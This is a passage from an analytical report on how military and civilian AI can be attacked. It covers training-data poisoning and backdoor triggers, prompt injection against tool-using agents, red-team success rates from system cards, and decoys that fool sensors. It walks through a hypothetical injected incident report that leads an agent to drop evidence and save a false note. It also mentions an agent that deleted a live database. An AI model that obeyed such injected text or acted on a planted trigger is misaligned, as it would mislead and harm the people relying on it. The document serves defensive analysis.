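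The follow-up doesn't confirm the figure of 250 documents for harmful behaviour. Hu and colleagues cut the number of documents from about 500,000, a 0.1% share, to 2,500. The 4-billion-parameter agent then misbehaved on 1.4% of prompts with the rare string, compared with 0.8% when there were 20 times as many documents. The lower rate with more documents only makes sense as noise, since each figure comes from a single training run. They did not repeat the reduction with the ordinary-text trigger, which had worked far better.

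If a backdoor's trigger occurs naturally at only one organisation, the developer's tests and every other customer's records will show no sign of it. Only the intended victim's ordinary work might reveal the backdoor, so an acceptance test on that organisation's own files is better evidence of how the system will behave there than a long record of good service elsewhere.

### Corruption as a military strategy

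Bresnick and Probasco (2026), in *The Data Is the Target*, argue that the rise of AI analysis based on large amounts of data makes it possible to use data corruption as a military strategy, which could have profound implications for civilian data too. They first describe how widely armed forces have adopted decision-support software. The United States has used Maven for targeting in its conflict with Iran. Russia, China and Israel are adopting similar systems, and Iran has reportedly used commercial AI models to find and target American bases. If commanders on all sides act on the output of such software, each side has a reason to interfere with the data the other's software learns from.

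The adoption is well documented, and so is the success of poisoning in the laboratory, but its use in war is less well documented. An opinion article in Breaking Defense (2026) says that civilian researchers have repeatedly documented adversarial content in the training data of widely used models, but that it is unclear whether the Pentagon has encountered the problem in its own systems. The article cites the UK AI Security Institute as one source of this evidence. The institute's 250-document study is not evidence that adversaries have placed such content, because the researchers planted the documents themselves.

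Other writing recommends or imagines such attacks. The Lieber Institute's *Data Poisoning as a Covert Weapon* (2025) argues that the United States should consider covertly degrading adversaries' AI and prepare for the same treatment. It reports no operation, but it is evidence that military thinkers take the idea seriously. A foresight study from the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, used interviews, a workshop and scenarios to explore how adversaries might counter NATO's military AI. IAPS's *AI Decision Support Systems*, a policy memo, includes data poisoning among failures that researchers have seen in experiments and that could plausibly affect military use. Bresnick and Probasco's argument gives planners good reason to expect attempts, but not the success rate they would need to forecast errors.

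### False claims aimed at chatbots

An adversary can also publish false claims, hoping that language models will absorb them. Hu and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Graf and colleagues, which found that propaganda can enter realistic systems for collecting web text. For the propaganda to affect users, the developer's filters must then keep the pages, training must change the model, and the change must survive later training and show up in answers to questions that people actually ask. Evidence that the pages get into the data does not establish that those answers change.

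Counting a chatbot's false answers can't establish that pages planted in its training data caused them. The chatbot may repeat a false claim because many ordinary websites do, or because it searched the web a moment earlier and found the adversary's page. Blocking the page would fix an answer that came from a search, whereas a claim learned in training might need more training to remove. A clean test would compare two models that differ only in whether their training data included the suspect pages, but outsiders can seldom run it because they don't control the training.

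A small average effect would be reassuring for most users, but not all. Suppose a chatbot repeats planted claims in answer to 5 questions out of 1,000 (0.5%), and all 5 concern a disputed border village that hardly anyone except the adversary has written about. An analyst responsible for that village would get mostly false answers, and those may be the only answers the adversary wanted to change.

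### Careless data and poisoned data

Careless and poisoned data can cause the same error, as with the clerk and the saboteur who both labelled every rocket launcher as a lorry. But an adversary can choose where the errors fall. Suppose a database of 20,000 bridges has the wrong weight limit for 200 of them. If the mistakes are scattered at random, a convoy that crosses 10 bridges has about a 10% chance of relying on at least one wrong entry. An adversary who knows the route can corrupt the weight limit for every bridge on it by changing only 10 entries.

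An audit may well miss this. Checking 500 entries at random would find about 5 of the 200 careless mistakes, enough for a rough estimate of the error rate, but would have only about a 22% chance of finding even one of the 10 errors the adversary planted. It would be better to focus on the bridges where an error would do the most harm, but then the auditors have to guess what the adversary wants.

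Carelessness can also leave systematic gaps in data. A commentary in War on the Rocks argues that the data feeding American military AI are overwhelmingly about enemy forces, and that no system is being built to understand how adversaries are embedded in the societies around them. Nobody planted that gap, and because it is known, planners can at least predict which questions the software will answer badly, but so can opponents who read the commentary.

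### Tracing sources

Provenance is the record of where data came from and who has handled them. An article from the US Army War College lists it as one basis for trusting software that describes the current state of targeting, maintenance or logistics. Good records let an operator exclude sources that an adversary could easily access. If a source later proves corrupt, they also show which models were trained on it. But they don't show that a source's content is true, and a trusted supplier may have copied from an untrusted one.

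Filtering suspicious documents may not stop an attack if the adversary has placed enough of them. A filter that removed 90% of poisoned documents would leave 25 out of 250, too few to have worked in the 2025 experiments, but 250 out of 2,500. The developer may know how well the filter performs on known examples but not how many documents the adversary has placed or whether they resemble those examples. In the follow-up study, the most effective documents read like ordinary technical prose.

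Searching the training data for the unwanted behaviour itself can fail completely. Bouaziz et al. (2026) showed in *Winter Soldier* that a language model can learn a secret response that appears nowhere in its training data. Poisoned tokens made up less than 0.005% of the text, and benchmark performance did not fall.

Since nobody can guarantee clean data, Hu and colleagues consider it more practical to check an agent's actions before it takes them and to restrict what it may do. If an agent has no access to the payroll system, an operator can predict that it won't alter the payroll, even without knowing whether the model contains a backdoor, as long as the restriction holds.

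## AI agents that read text written by an adversary

An adversary can influence an AI agent without tampering with its training. Agents read emails, web pages and reports while they work, and an adversary may have written some of them. Prompt injection means putting text in such material so that the agent treats it as an instruction.

### Instructions and data in one text

A program built on a language model usually joins the developer's instructions, the user's request and any documents into one text, the prompt. David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), points out in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that the model only predicts the next token of this text, and that nothing in the process separates instructions from data. In the article's example, a recruiter asks a model to score CVs. A candidate can hide an instruction in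 a CV to approve it, and the model may follow that instruction.

Older software had a similar problem. Attackers found they could type fragments of SQL, a language for querying databases, into a web form and get the database to run them. Developers eventually stopped this with parameterised queries, which fix the command in advance so that the database treats anything a visitor types as data. These attacks peaked around 2010 and are now rare.

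A language model has no obvious place for such a barrier. Developers can train the model to give priority to their own instructions, and they can mark documents as data or scan them for suspicious text. These measures make attacks harder, but David C describes them as laying a distinction between instructions and data over a technology that doesn't make one. Blocking known phrases is especially weak, because an attacker can reword them endlessly. The NCSC article concludes that there is "a good chance" that nobody will ever fix prompt injection as thoroughly as SQL injection. OpenAI has also said that the problem may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection*. Both judgements concern current language models, and a different design might keep instructions and data apart.

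An injected instruction can make a text-only chatbot give a bad answer, which a person may or may not believe, but it can make an agent with tools send an email or delete a file. Security researchers call a program a "confused deputy" when someone without its privileges tricks it into using them. David C calls language models "inherently confusable" and advises developers to assume the worst case, in which the attacker has direct access to every tool the agent can use.

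### One hostile report among forty

Suppose a port authority uses an AI agent to prepare a morning briefing for its guards. Forty incident reports have come in overnight, some from patrols and some through a form on the port's public website. Six concern Pier 4, where thieves have been trying the locks. The thieves wrote one of the six, in which they describe a broken lamp and tell whoever compiles the briefing to treat the Pier 4 reports as duplicates.

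1. The agent reads the reports, takes the sentence as an instruction and sets aside all six from Pier 4.
2. It counts the other 34 by location. Pier 4 has none.
3. It opens camera footage for the three busiest locations. With six reports Pier 4 would have been among them, but now the agent never opens the footage that shows the thieves.
4. It drafts a patrol plan that moves the Pier 4 guard to Pier 9.
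5. It saves a note for the next day that Pier 4 tends to produce duplicate reports.

Only the first step contains a mistake. The count is correct for the 34 reports, the choice of footage follows from the count, and the plan fits both, so a supervisor who compares the plan with the count won't find the mistake. The supervisor would have to check the original reports, which is the work the agent was supposed to save. The thieves don't need to send anything the next morning, because their claim is already in the agent's notes.

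When a spammer fools a filter, one message gets through. Here one sentence changed a count, a search, a plan and a stored note.

### Why an agent's behaviour is harder to forecast

In *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026), Richard, Frase and colleagues reviewed 240 published practices for testing military AI and examined the assumptions behind each. They found that agents undermine many of these assumptions, including that testers can divide a system's behaviour into kinds and test a sample of each.

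A malware detector has two possible answers. An agent that chooses among ten actions at each of six steps has a million possible sequences, and sequences that look similar can have very different effects. In an example from the paper, an agent proposes two changes to the deployment of army units. One moves a maintenance unit between support areas. The other removes the unit screening the main force an hour before that force goes into action. Testers might classify both as reassignments and check only one.

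Variation early in a run also affects later steps, because the result of each step becomes part of the input to the next. This makes repeated trials less informative than they look. If testers run the port's agent 100 times from the same saved notes, and the notes contain the thieves' claim, all 100 runs start with the same error. The usual formula for the standard error would treat the runs as 100 independent cases, but as evidence about the starting error, they are closer to one case. Richard and colleagues add that an agent with a memory may behave differently from one week to the next without any change to its software. The operator's records would therefore still show the version that passed the test.

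Testers can't fix all the inputs in advance either, because the agent picks some of its sources during the run. In another of the paper's examples, an agent tracks shipping for a naval force and decides which sensors to query based on the gaps it has found. When testers change the scenario, the agent may query different sensors, and the testers can no longer tell whether the new scenario or the new sources produced the result. An adversary can also influence which sources an agent picks, as the thieves did when their sentence kept the agent away from the footage.

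The paper acknowledges that it derives these difficulties from how agents work rather than from trials. It gives good reasons to expect larger errors in forecasts about agents but doesn't estimate how much larger.

### Agents in military use

MeriTalk reported that the Pentagon, which the Trump administration has renamed the Department of War, announced a project called Agent Network on 25 June 2026. The Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting* describes agents that continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and present commanders with options "within seconds". The department states that the network does not select or strike targets by itself, and promises rigorous testing and oversight. The project builds on work by Palantir, whose software underlies Maven, and by a company called Lumbra.

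Intelligence systems contain a good deal of text written by adversaries, such as intercepted messages and captured documents. A commander who makes the final decision can reject a bad option that AI agents propose, but is much less protected against an option they leave out, because discovering it would require searching the sources. Getting options within seconds helps only if the commander spends some of the saved time checking the agents' work.

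The announcement does not explain how the agents will separate instructions from intelligence. Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* (2026) quotes a defence intelligence security official outside the project on the many agents Pentagon offices are now building. The official was enthusiastic about them but said that tracking how each one performs is a major challenge.

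The US Army also plans to use agents in network defence. *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations* (2026) reports that an Army task force has "mapped out" an entire Cyber Protection Team made up of agents, including network analysts. Agents in that role would probably read logs and files from compromised computers, and intruders can leave text in both. For example, a malware author could put a comment in the code addressed to the AI that will later examine it.

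Prompt injection happens outside the laboratory. David C writes that people regularly report it in systems that use generative AI, and that OWASP, a software security organisation, lists it as the first attack to consider when building on language models. These reports, like the public database of AI failures, don't show how often attacks succeed. Agents with broad permissions can also do serious damage by accident. Defense One mentions a company whose agent wiped a live database, and doesn't suggest that an attacker was involved.

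### One attempt and a hundred

An opponent who fails to inject an instruction can often try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

With p = 1% and k = 100, this is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Attempts can take very little effort, since an attacker can send the same email to a thousand inboxes.

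But attempts are seldom independent. An opponent who learns from each failure has a better chance the next time. If the chance starts at 1% and rises by one percentage point with every attempt, the chance of at least one success passes 63% by the 14th attempt instead of the 100th.

Attempts can also fail together. If one agent in 100 always obeys a certain injected sentence and the other 99 never do, the average success rate is 1%, but sending the sentence 100 times to one randomly chosen agent also has only a 1% chance of ever working. An operator who knows only that single attempts succeed 1% of the time therefore can't tell whether a series of 100 attempts will succeed 1% of the time or almost always.

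Failed attempts may give the opponent away, too. David C recommends logging an agent's failed tool calls, because an attacker will probably have to refine an attack and the early versions may show up there. Suppose each failure carries a 5% risk that the operator notices and shuts the opponent out. With a 1% chance of success per attempt, the opponent succeeds before being shut out with probability

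0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.05) ≈ 17%

however many attempts the opponent is prepared to make. Good monitoring can thus do as much for an operator as a lower success rate per attempt.

### Current success rates

The security company Gray Swan built a test of prompt injection together with several model developers and two government bodies, Britain's AI Security Institute and America's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The test has 37 scenarios in which an agent writes code, uses tools or operates a computer through its screen, while hostile text is meant to make it leak private data, destroy files or send money. Gray Swan took the attacks from public competitions and kept 1,804 that worked well across different models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published in September, gives the chance that an attacker succeeds within a given number of attempts.

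| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |

Among other developers' models, Gemini 3.7 Flash had the best result, 9.2% after 15 attempts, and most of the others were between 24% and 53%. Anthropic's models had low rates, and its newer ones may do better still. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports results similar to or better than those of Opus 5 on every prompt injection test it includes.

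Rates like these go out of date quickly, even when the model stays the same. In July, Opus 5 had a rate of 2.0% after 15 attempts on an earlier version of the Gray Swan test, according to The Decoder. By September, its rate was 4.8%. The test had gained nine scenarios and 670 attacks, and Anthropic had changed the set-up so that its filters could pass some requests to an older model. Anthropic found that the new set-up made little difference, so the added scenarios and attacks probably explain most of the increase.

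The competition attacks are also fixed, so they do not adjust to the model being tested. Anthropic warns that fixed sets can give "a false sense of security", and cites an October 2025 study in which adaptive attacks got past published defences. Gray Swan therefore also trains a program to attack agents in 40 coding scenarios. The program is trained against earlier Claude models, then gets 200 attempts at each scenario against the newer ones. Gray Swan recently built a stronger version by training it for longer on more varied attacks. The table shows the results of both versions against models running without special protection from prompt injection.

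| Model | Successful attempts, older attacker | Successful attempts, stronger attacker | Scenarios broken, older attacker | Scenarios broken, stronger attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 56.87% | 31 of 40 | 38 of 40 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.68% | 90.93% | 27 of 40 | 40 of 40 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 19.47% | 7 of 40 | 36 of 40 |

Opus 5 went from 2.68% to 90.93% when only the attacker changed. The ranking also changed, so a buyer using the older results would have judged Opus 5 more than three times as resistant as Fable 5.1 and chosen the model that did worse against the stronger attacker.

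Anthropic considers these conditions much easier for the attacker than real ones, because the program practised on the test scenarios themselves and could fail 199 times without consequences. The objection is fair, since few criminals would have such an advantage over a particular company. But anyone can buy access to a public model, so a patient attacker can at least practise on the model, if not on the company's own setup of tools and documents.

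Added safeguards help most against an opponent with few attempts. Anthropic's probes inspect what a tool returns and flag text that looks like an injected instruction before the agent acts on it. On Fable 5.1, they cut the stronger attacker's success rate from 56.87% to 12.80% of attempts, but with 200 attempts per scenario it still broke 36 of the 40 scenarios, down from 38. With the probes in place, the older attacker succeeded in 2.05% of attempts. If attempts were independent and every scenario equally difficult, it would have broken about 39 scenarios at that rate. It broke 18, so some scenarios must have been much harder than others.

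In the coding tests, a filter meant to prevent misuse for hacking sent most of the requests intended for Fable 5.1 to the older Opus 4.8 (about 64% in the stronger test). All the successful attacks came through those redirected requests, and none came through the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. The filter had made the product more vulnerable to these attacks, and anyone forecasting from the model's name would have missed this.

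Anthropic got its best result with agents that use a web browser. With the probes and a second filter that blocks dangerous actions, none of 1,100 attempts in 110 scenarios succeeded. The attacks had previously worked on an older model, Opus 4.7, so the test is weak evidence of how well the two filters would stop an opponent who adjusts to them.

Developers are hard to compare because they publish different information. Early in 2026, VentureBeat compared three developers and found that only one showed how attackers' success rises with the number of attempts. Newer models are not always more resistant. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* notes that Mythos 5 and its safeguards had become less effective at blocking prompt injection, and criticizes Anthropic for reporting this under a reassuring headline. The analysis found similar setbacks in OpenAI's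 documents for GPT-5.5.

### Limits that hold whatever the agent reads

David C favours restricting what an agent can do to defend against prompt injection, as Hu and colleagues do for backdoors, and wants ordinary software to enforce the limits. One simple rule is that when a model processes text from someone, its privileges drop to that person's. For example, an agent reading a stranger's email can't use any tool that strangers aren't allowed to use.

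At the port, members of the public may submit reports but may not cancel other people's reports or move guards. Under this rule, an ordinary program would count the reports, and the agent that reads the public ones could not change the count, choose the footage or save notes for the next day. The thieves' sentence might still spoil the summary of the public reports, but the supervisor would know in advance that it could do nothing more. This forecast depends on the software that enforces the permissions, which engineers can inspect and test more easily than a language model.

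The rule delays the response to genuine warnings, because a dock worker's message can't move a guard until a person has read it. The Record reports that the person who proposed one safeguard admitted it would "massively limit the capabilities of AI agents". Those limits may be too severe for some uses, and David C advises that a language model may be the wrong tool for a system that can't tolerate the remaining risk.

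Intelligence work is a hard case because an agent is useful there only if it can combine an enemy's words with secret information. Under a strict version of the rule, it would lose access to the secrets as soon as it opened an intercepted message. An agency could divide the work between two agents. One would read the hostile text and fill in a form with a place, a date and a number of vehicles, and ordinary software would reject anything else. The other would see the secrets and the completed form, but never the message. An injected instruction could falsify an entry on the form but could not reach the agent that holds the secrets. The enemy could still lie about the number of vehicles, as it could to a human analyst.

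## Deceiving a system that works as designed

Deception means arranging false evidence in the world so that a system working as designed reaches a false conclusion. It doesn't require a flaw in the software. Suppose engineers set a radar to report any object that reflects like an attack drone. An adversary then flies a foam model past it, with a reflector inside that imitates the drone's reflection. The radar measures the reflection and applies its rule correctly, but it reports an attack drone when there is none.

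Waltzman and Szayna (2019), in *First, Manage Security Threats to Machine Learning*, describe an American tank brigade whose computer vision mistakes grenade flashes for cannon fire, so its crews shoot at their own comrades two miles away. The event was real, but the tanks had no computer vision, so people must have misread the flashes. Waltzman and Szayna also describe an experiment in which a vision system mistook a revolver for a mousetrap after someone rotated the gun. They call both cases deception. A flash two miles away can mislead anyone, but the rotation exploited a flaw in the model, since no person would confuse a revolver with a mousetrap.

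Developers can often correct such a flaw by retraining the model on rotated revolvers. Retraining can't separate two objects that give the sensor the same reading. If a share r of the objects behind a given reading are armed drones and the rest are decoys, then

lowest possible error = min(r, 1 − r)

for any classifier that has only that reading to go on. At r = 60%, the best policy is to call every object armed, which is wrong 40% of the time. A larger model trained on more data would do no better. The operator needs further evidence, such as a second sensor, and the opponent decides what r will be.

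### Camouflage and dummies

A rough test for telling deception from an exploited flaw is whether a competent person with the same sensor data would make the same mistake. Covering a gun with a net so well that a photograph shows only leaves is deception, because an analyst and a classifier will both miss the gun. A painted pattern exploits a flaw if it makes the classifier report a bus while any analyst can see a gun.

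Mannequins are harder to classify because the same dummy can deceive a system that works as designed from far away and exploit a weakness in it from closer up. *Russia ‘uses dummy soldiers’ to fool Ukrainian drones* (Miller, 2026) reported in November that Russia was putting dummies in trenches, and warned that AI systems could mistake them for soldiers. From high up, both people and software may mistake a dummy in a helmet for a soldier. From closer, a person might notice that the figure hasn't moved for an hour, while software that judges one frame at a time would still classify it as a soldier.

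Whether a deceived system worked as designed also depends on its specification. Software that reports a mannequin has met a specification to find human shapes, but not one to find soldiers. Asking whether a person would have been fooled is an imperfect test too, since a thermal camera may detect a warm engine under a net that hides it from the eye. A stricter test is whether the data the system received could have revealed the truth. If so, better software might have got the answer right, and testing might have exposed the weakness beforehand. If not, the operator can predict the error only by predicting what the opponent will do.

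### The Marines and the cardboard box

By that test, a famous story about fooling a military AI system mostly illustrates a flaw in the system. Paul Scharre tells it in *Four Battlegrounds*, and Task & Purpose retells it in *Marines outwitted an AI security camera by hiding in a cardboard box*. DARPA was developing a system to detect people approaching an infantry squad. Marines walked around in front of it for six days to supply training data. On the seventh day, eight of them tried to reach it undetected, and all succeeded. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two crept up under a cardboard box, and one held a stripped fir tree in front of him.

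Any human guard would have noticed the box. The model had learned to recognise people walking, so it missed the Marines when they weren't walking. Of their tricks, only the fir tree resembles ordinary camouflage. The Marines found these tricks in just a day, but they had seen what the system was trained on, and an enemy usually wouldn't have.

The story is thinly documented. Scharre heard it from Phil Root, a deputy director at DARPA. HotHardware's *Marines Fooled A DARPA Robot With A Hilarious Metal Gear Solid Trick* drew on an excerpt from Scharre's book that a journalist had posted online. WashU's *The AI battlefield* (2023) also takes the story from the book, but changes the 300 metres to 300 yards, so neither retelling is independent confirmation. Eight attempts are also a small sample. A system that detected 30% of such approaches would still miss all eight about 6% of the time (0.7⁸)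 if the attempts were independent, and these were not all independent, because at least four of the Marines worked in pairs. Scharre told Task & Purpose that the result did not indicate what AI could do in 2023, so it is an even poorer guide to the systems of 2026.

### Decoys over Ukraine

The war in Ukraine provides evidence on a far larger scale, though mostly about deceiving radars and people. Since 2024 Russia has sent unarmed decoys along with its Shahed attack drones, which it builds under the name Geran. *Deception in Mass Autonomous Warfare* (Maurin, 2026) describes two types of decoy, the foam Gerbera and the wooden Parodiya. Both carry a Luneburg lens, which reflects radar so strongly that a small drone looks like a larger one. According to an expert quoted in Ukrinform's *Enemy now using more decoy drones than Shaheds*, defenders can hardly tell a decoy from a Shahed until they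 shoot it down, especially at night.

In February 2025, a Ukrainian air force spokesman said that half of Russia's drones were armed and half were decoys (Romanenko, 2025, *Ukrainian Air Force reveals tactics of Russian drone attacks on Ukraine*). *December 2025 Updated Analysis of Russian Shahed-type UAVs Deployment Against Ukraine* (Anokhin, 2026) lists 5,131 launches that month, of which 3,065, or 60%, were armed. The Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, a German political foundation, put the armed share at about 63% for February 2026. Anokhin writes for an independent institute but takes the armed share from official reports, so the December figure doesn't independently confirm the Ukrainian government's. Russia also varies the mix between raids. Up to 80% of the drones may be armed in small raids, but only 300 of 653 were armed on the night of 5 December 2025.

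Decoys distort the defenders' record of their own performance. Anokhin counts 886 hits in December, which is 17% of all launches but 29% of the armed drones. A planner who applied the lower rate to 1,000 armed drones would forecast about 170 hits when the record supports about 290. (Some decoys carry small charges, so a few of the hits may be theirs.)

It is less clear whether decoys help the armed drones get through. On the night of 26 December, Russia launched 519 drones, 300 of them armed, and only 25 hit anything. In some smaller attacks, 70% to 80% of the armed drones hit something. But large attacks often reach deep into Ukraine, while many of the effective attacks strike near the border or the front, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of decoys. Anokhin also thinks large attacks are mainly meant to exhaust air defences so that Russia's more expensive missiles get through.

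The usual argument for decoys is about money. Maurin puts the price of a decoy below $10,000 and that of a Western interceptor missile at several hundred thousand to several million dollars. If a defender fires one interceptor costing c at every drone and never misses, and a share r of the drones are armed, then

cost per armed drone stopped = c / r

With r at 60%, a defender firing $1 million missiles spends $1.67 million per armed drone. But CSIS's *Calculating the Cost-Effectiveness of Russia’s Drone Strikes* points out that Ukraine has cheaper defences, including heavy machine guns and false satellite navigation signals. Ukraine's Sting interceptor drone costs $2,500, or about $4,200 per armed drone by the same formula. The Missile Defense Advocacy Alliance (2026) prices a Shahed at about $70,000, so a defender with enough Stings can afford to shoot at everything. Decoys would then mainly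 take up crews' time and attention.

None of these figures shows a decoy fooling an AI classifier. Maurin wants armies to aim deception at the enemy's whole automated chain of sensing, classification and decision, but writes that the effect on classifiers is "my proposal, not an observed result". Maurin founded Fog Defence, which develops decoys, and so has a commercial interest in the proposal. Maurin expects a new false signature to work best the first time a system encounters it, because a system trained on confirmed fakes will learn to label them, but adds that neither the initial success nor the learning is automatic.

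Maurin observed a human reaction to a false signal. On 5 January 2025, at a command post in Pokrovsk, Maurin made a fake radio call for help, pretending to be in a trench that Ukrainian troops might already have lost. Two minutes later, a drone's thermal camera showed two soldiers leaving a bunker to check the trench, apparently with a prisoner. This told the Ukrainians that the Russians held the trench. Any system that responds visibly to false signals could give its operator away like this. Some of the drones Russia sends carry reconnaissance equipment and help locate Ukrainian radars, according to Militarnyi's *OSINT* (2026).

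Ryan and Singer (2025), in *The Future of Deception in War*, write that deception can target the human mind, the machines people rely on, or both. American doctrine, as they summarise it, normally treats the enemy's sensors only as a way to feed false information to a commander. In their opening example, which also targets people, Ukrainian drones dropped speakers playing recorded voices behind Russian lines near the village of Lyptsi in December 2024. Remote-controlled vehicles then attacked from elsewhere.

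### Jamming, guidance and an armed decoy

Spoofing is a clear case of deception. It replaces a signal with a false one, so a navigation receiver that is working correctly computes the wrong position. Jamming covers the signal with noise instead, and the operator can usually tell that the signal is gone.

Early Gerans navigated by motion sensors and satellite signals, using a basic four-element antenna. They became vulnerable as Ukraine's jamming and spoofing improved, according to CEPA's *How Russian drone developers outpace the West*. Russia responded with 16-element antennas, which can shut out interference from more directions, and with cameras and radio modems that let operators steer the drones in flight. *Russian Drone Warfare* (2025) explains that Russia also introduced small drones on the front line that are guided through a fibre-optic cable and resist jamming because they don't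 depend on radio.

Some newer drones can finish an attack without the operator. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s AI drones hammer Russian supply lines* (2026) describes how a Geran's operator picks out a truck or locomotive from about a kilometre away and locks the drone onto it. Machine vision software then steers the drone the rest of the way, even if jamming cuts the radio link. Russia has begun fitting the same equipment to the $10,000 Gerbera.

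At 180 km/h, the software would control the drone for the last 20 seconds. Meduza's *How drones came to decide the war in Ukraine* (2026) notes that every drone still needs at least one human operator, so a dummy truck would have to fool the operator first. The war has therefore provided little evidence about deceiving software that chooses its own targets. But onboard guidance makes interfering with the radio link less effective than it was, which gives defenders more reason to alter what the camera sees.

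Russia has also armed a decoy drone, the Gerbera. Rushton (2026), in *Russia adapts decoy drone for one-way attacks*, reports that Ukrainian military intelligence examined an enlarged version with a 25-kilogram warhead and a range of 1,200 kilometres. A gun crew or classifier that has learned to ignore Gerberas to save ammunition might now let armed ones through, unless it can tell the larger model from the old one.

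Much of the contest does not involve deception. Ukraine's interceptor drones gained the advantage in the spring of 2026, and Russia responded with jet-powered drones too fast for most of them. *A war of drones* (Harasym, Kelm and Holovinskyi, 2026) counts about 350 jets in June and 1,500 in July. Over those two months, the share of drones that Ukraine intercepted fell from 90.1% to 86.8%, according to the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung. The jets outran interceptors whether or not crews had identified them correctly. In early 2025, Ukrainian analysts foresaw the change, but RUSI's *Russia's New Cruise Missiles and the Rapid Iteration Trap* reports that their warnings went unheeded.

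By late November, the 2025 figures for the share of decoys were out of date. Vivdych (2026) reports in *Ukraine shot down 77% of Russia's jet Shaheds in a week* that Ukraine stopped 77% of the jets and 91% of the other drones, while 255 jets and roughly 70 others got through. These figures imply that Russia launched about 1,100 jets and 780 other drones, so jets made up nearly 60% of that week's launches.

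### True reports that nobody believes

Decoys can go on doing harm after the operator has found out about them. Suppose a system detects 95% of missile launchers and seldom reports anything else. With ten launchers in the area, almost every report is true. The enemy then sets out 90 dummies that give the same reading. If R is the number of real launchers and D the number of dummies,

P(real | report) = R / (R + D)

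which is now 10%. The system still finds 95% of the launchers, but an operator who waits to confirm each report will act late on the real ones. An operator who doesn't know how many dummies there are can't even say what a report is worth. With ten dummies it would be 50%.

Ryan and Singer distinguish deception that increases ambiguity from deception that reduces it by making a wrong alternative attractive. The difference affects how much warning an operator gets. Ninety dummies scattered over a district create ambiguity, and a well-calibrated system would lower its confidence scores in response. A single convincing fake headquarters may produce a wrong answer with a high score, and nothing in the output would prompt the operator to doubt it.

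An opponent can also make true evidence look false. RAND's *Military Deception* (2019), a commentary first published by War on the Rocks, predicts "fog of war machines" that plan deception automatically. It suggests that armies will add the telltale marks of computer-generated fakes to their genuine signals. Software that screens out fakes would then discard real messages, and its developers would have fewer certified real examples to learn from. Though only a prediction, this shows why a fake detector alone can't restore an operator's confidence.

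### Deceiving several sensors at once

A defender can respond to a decoy that fools one sensor by adding another, but the second sensor's value depends on how the software combines the two. Suppose a decoy launcher fools a radar 90% of the time and a camera 20% of the time, and a real launcher under a net escapes the radar 10% of the time and the camera 60% of the time. If the two sensors err independently, the results are as follows.

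| Rule for reporting a launcher | Decoys reported | Real launchers missed |
|---|---|---|
| Both sensors must agree | 18% | 64% |
| One sensor is enough | 92% | 6% |

Requiring both sensors to agree rules out most decoys but lets the enemy hide a launcher by defeating only the easier sensor. Accepting a detection from either sensor makes a launcher hard to hide but easy to fake. Real systems usually weigh scores from the sensors instead of applying these rules, but they face the same trade-off, and an opponent who learns the weights can use them to choose between hiding and faking.

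As with other backups, an enemy will try to make both sensors fail together. If it builds a dummy that fools the camera whenever it fools the radar, 90% of decoys pass even when both sensors must agree. Military planners aim for this consistency. American doctrine, in Ryan and Singer's summary, centralises the planning of a deception so that all its elements support the same story, and NATO's requires that the enemy be able to verify the story through its own means of collection. The U.S. Army's *Like Moths to a False Flame* pairs physical decoys with signals that imitate real targets.

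An extra sensor still makes deception harder if it measures something the opponent hasn't thought to fake. For example, a Luneburg lens doesn't change a drone's engine noise, and the Missile Defense Advocacy Alliance describes defences that combine radar with acoustic detection.

### Transparency and surprise

Some deceptions have become harder. An article in Small Wars Journal (2026) advises the US Army to assume that opponents are always watching its ground units through satellite images, drones with thermal cameras and equipment that locates radio emissions. An army faking a brigade under such observation would need to keep false radio traffic, heat, vehicle tracks and movement consistent for as long as the enemy kept looking. Faster analysis would also help the enemy compare those signs before the fake had served its purpose.

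The same article concludes that small units should practise active deception because hiding is no longer enough. Defense One (2025) likewise describes battlefield awareness spreading while the tools of deception multiply. In *AI-enabled deception threatens future operations, raises chances of large conflict* (Tucker, 2026), officials call the information environment "much less transparent" than in the past and expect AI to make it worse. These practitioners' judgements are compatible, since more sensors make a real column of tanks difficult to hide, but a foam drone or a forged message is still cheap to make.

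*Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Surprise* (Brenner, 2026) applies the argument to governments. Brenner, a former head of US counterintelligence policy, expects AI to improve planning and short-term political forecasting, but not to eliminate strategic surprise. Some data will be missing because secretive states are hard to observe, or because laws and classification rules keep datasets apart. Opponents will falsify other data, which AI helps them do in bulk. Governments also react to one another's forecasts. In *Myth of the AI Oracle* (2026), Brenner contrasts governments with the weather, which doesn't change because someone carries an umbrella.

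Brenner cites a case from 1962, when the United States flew no U-2 spy planes over Cuba for 38 days. Without photographs, CIA analysts concluded that the Soviet Union had placed no offensive missiles there, since it had never done such a thing before. Brenner thinks an AI system trained only on historical data would tend to make the same error. That is plausible, but it is a thought experiment, and a system that knew how long the flights had stopped might have reported more uncertainty.

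In 1973 Israel's head of military intelligence dismissed ample evidence that Egypt would attack across the Suez Canal. The case shows that a leader can ignore a warning from any source, but it isn't evidence that software would have failed to give one. Software built without his assumptions might have done better.

Brenner's conclusion is modest, since no method of analysis has ever eliminated surprise. It would still hold even if AI made surprises much rarer. Brenner gives no estimate of how often AI warnings would fail, which a government would need to know before relying on them. The most useful point for such a government is Brenner's argument that surprise would become more likely if its AI systems reached a consensus, though Brenner expects competing systems to disagree. This could happen if ten systems all read the same forged reports. Their agreement would add nothing to the evidence,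 but officials might take it for ten separate confirmations.

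## Telling an attack from an accident after the event

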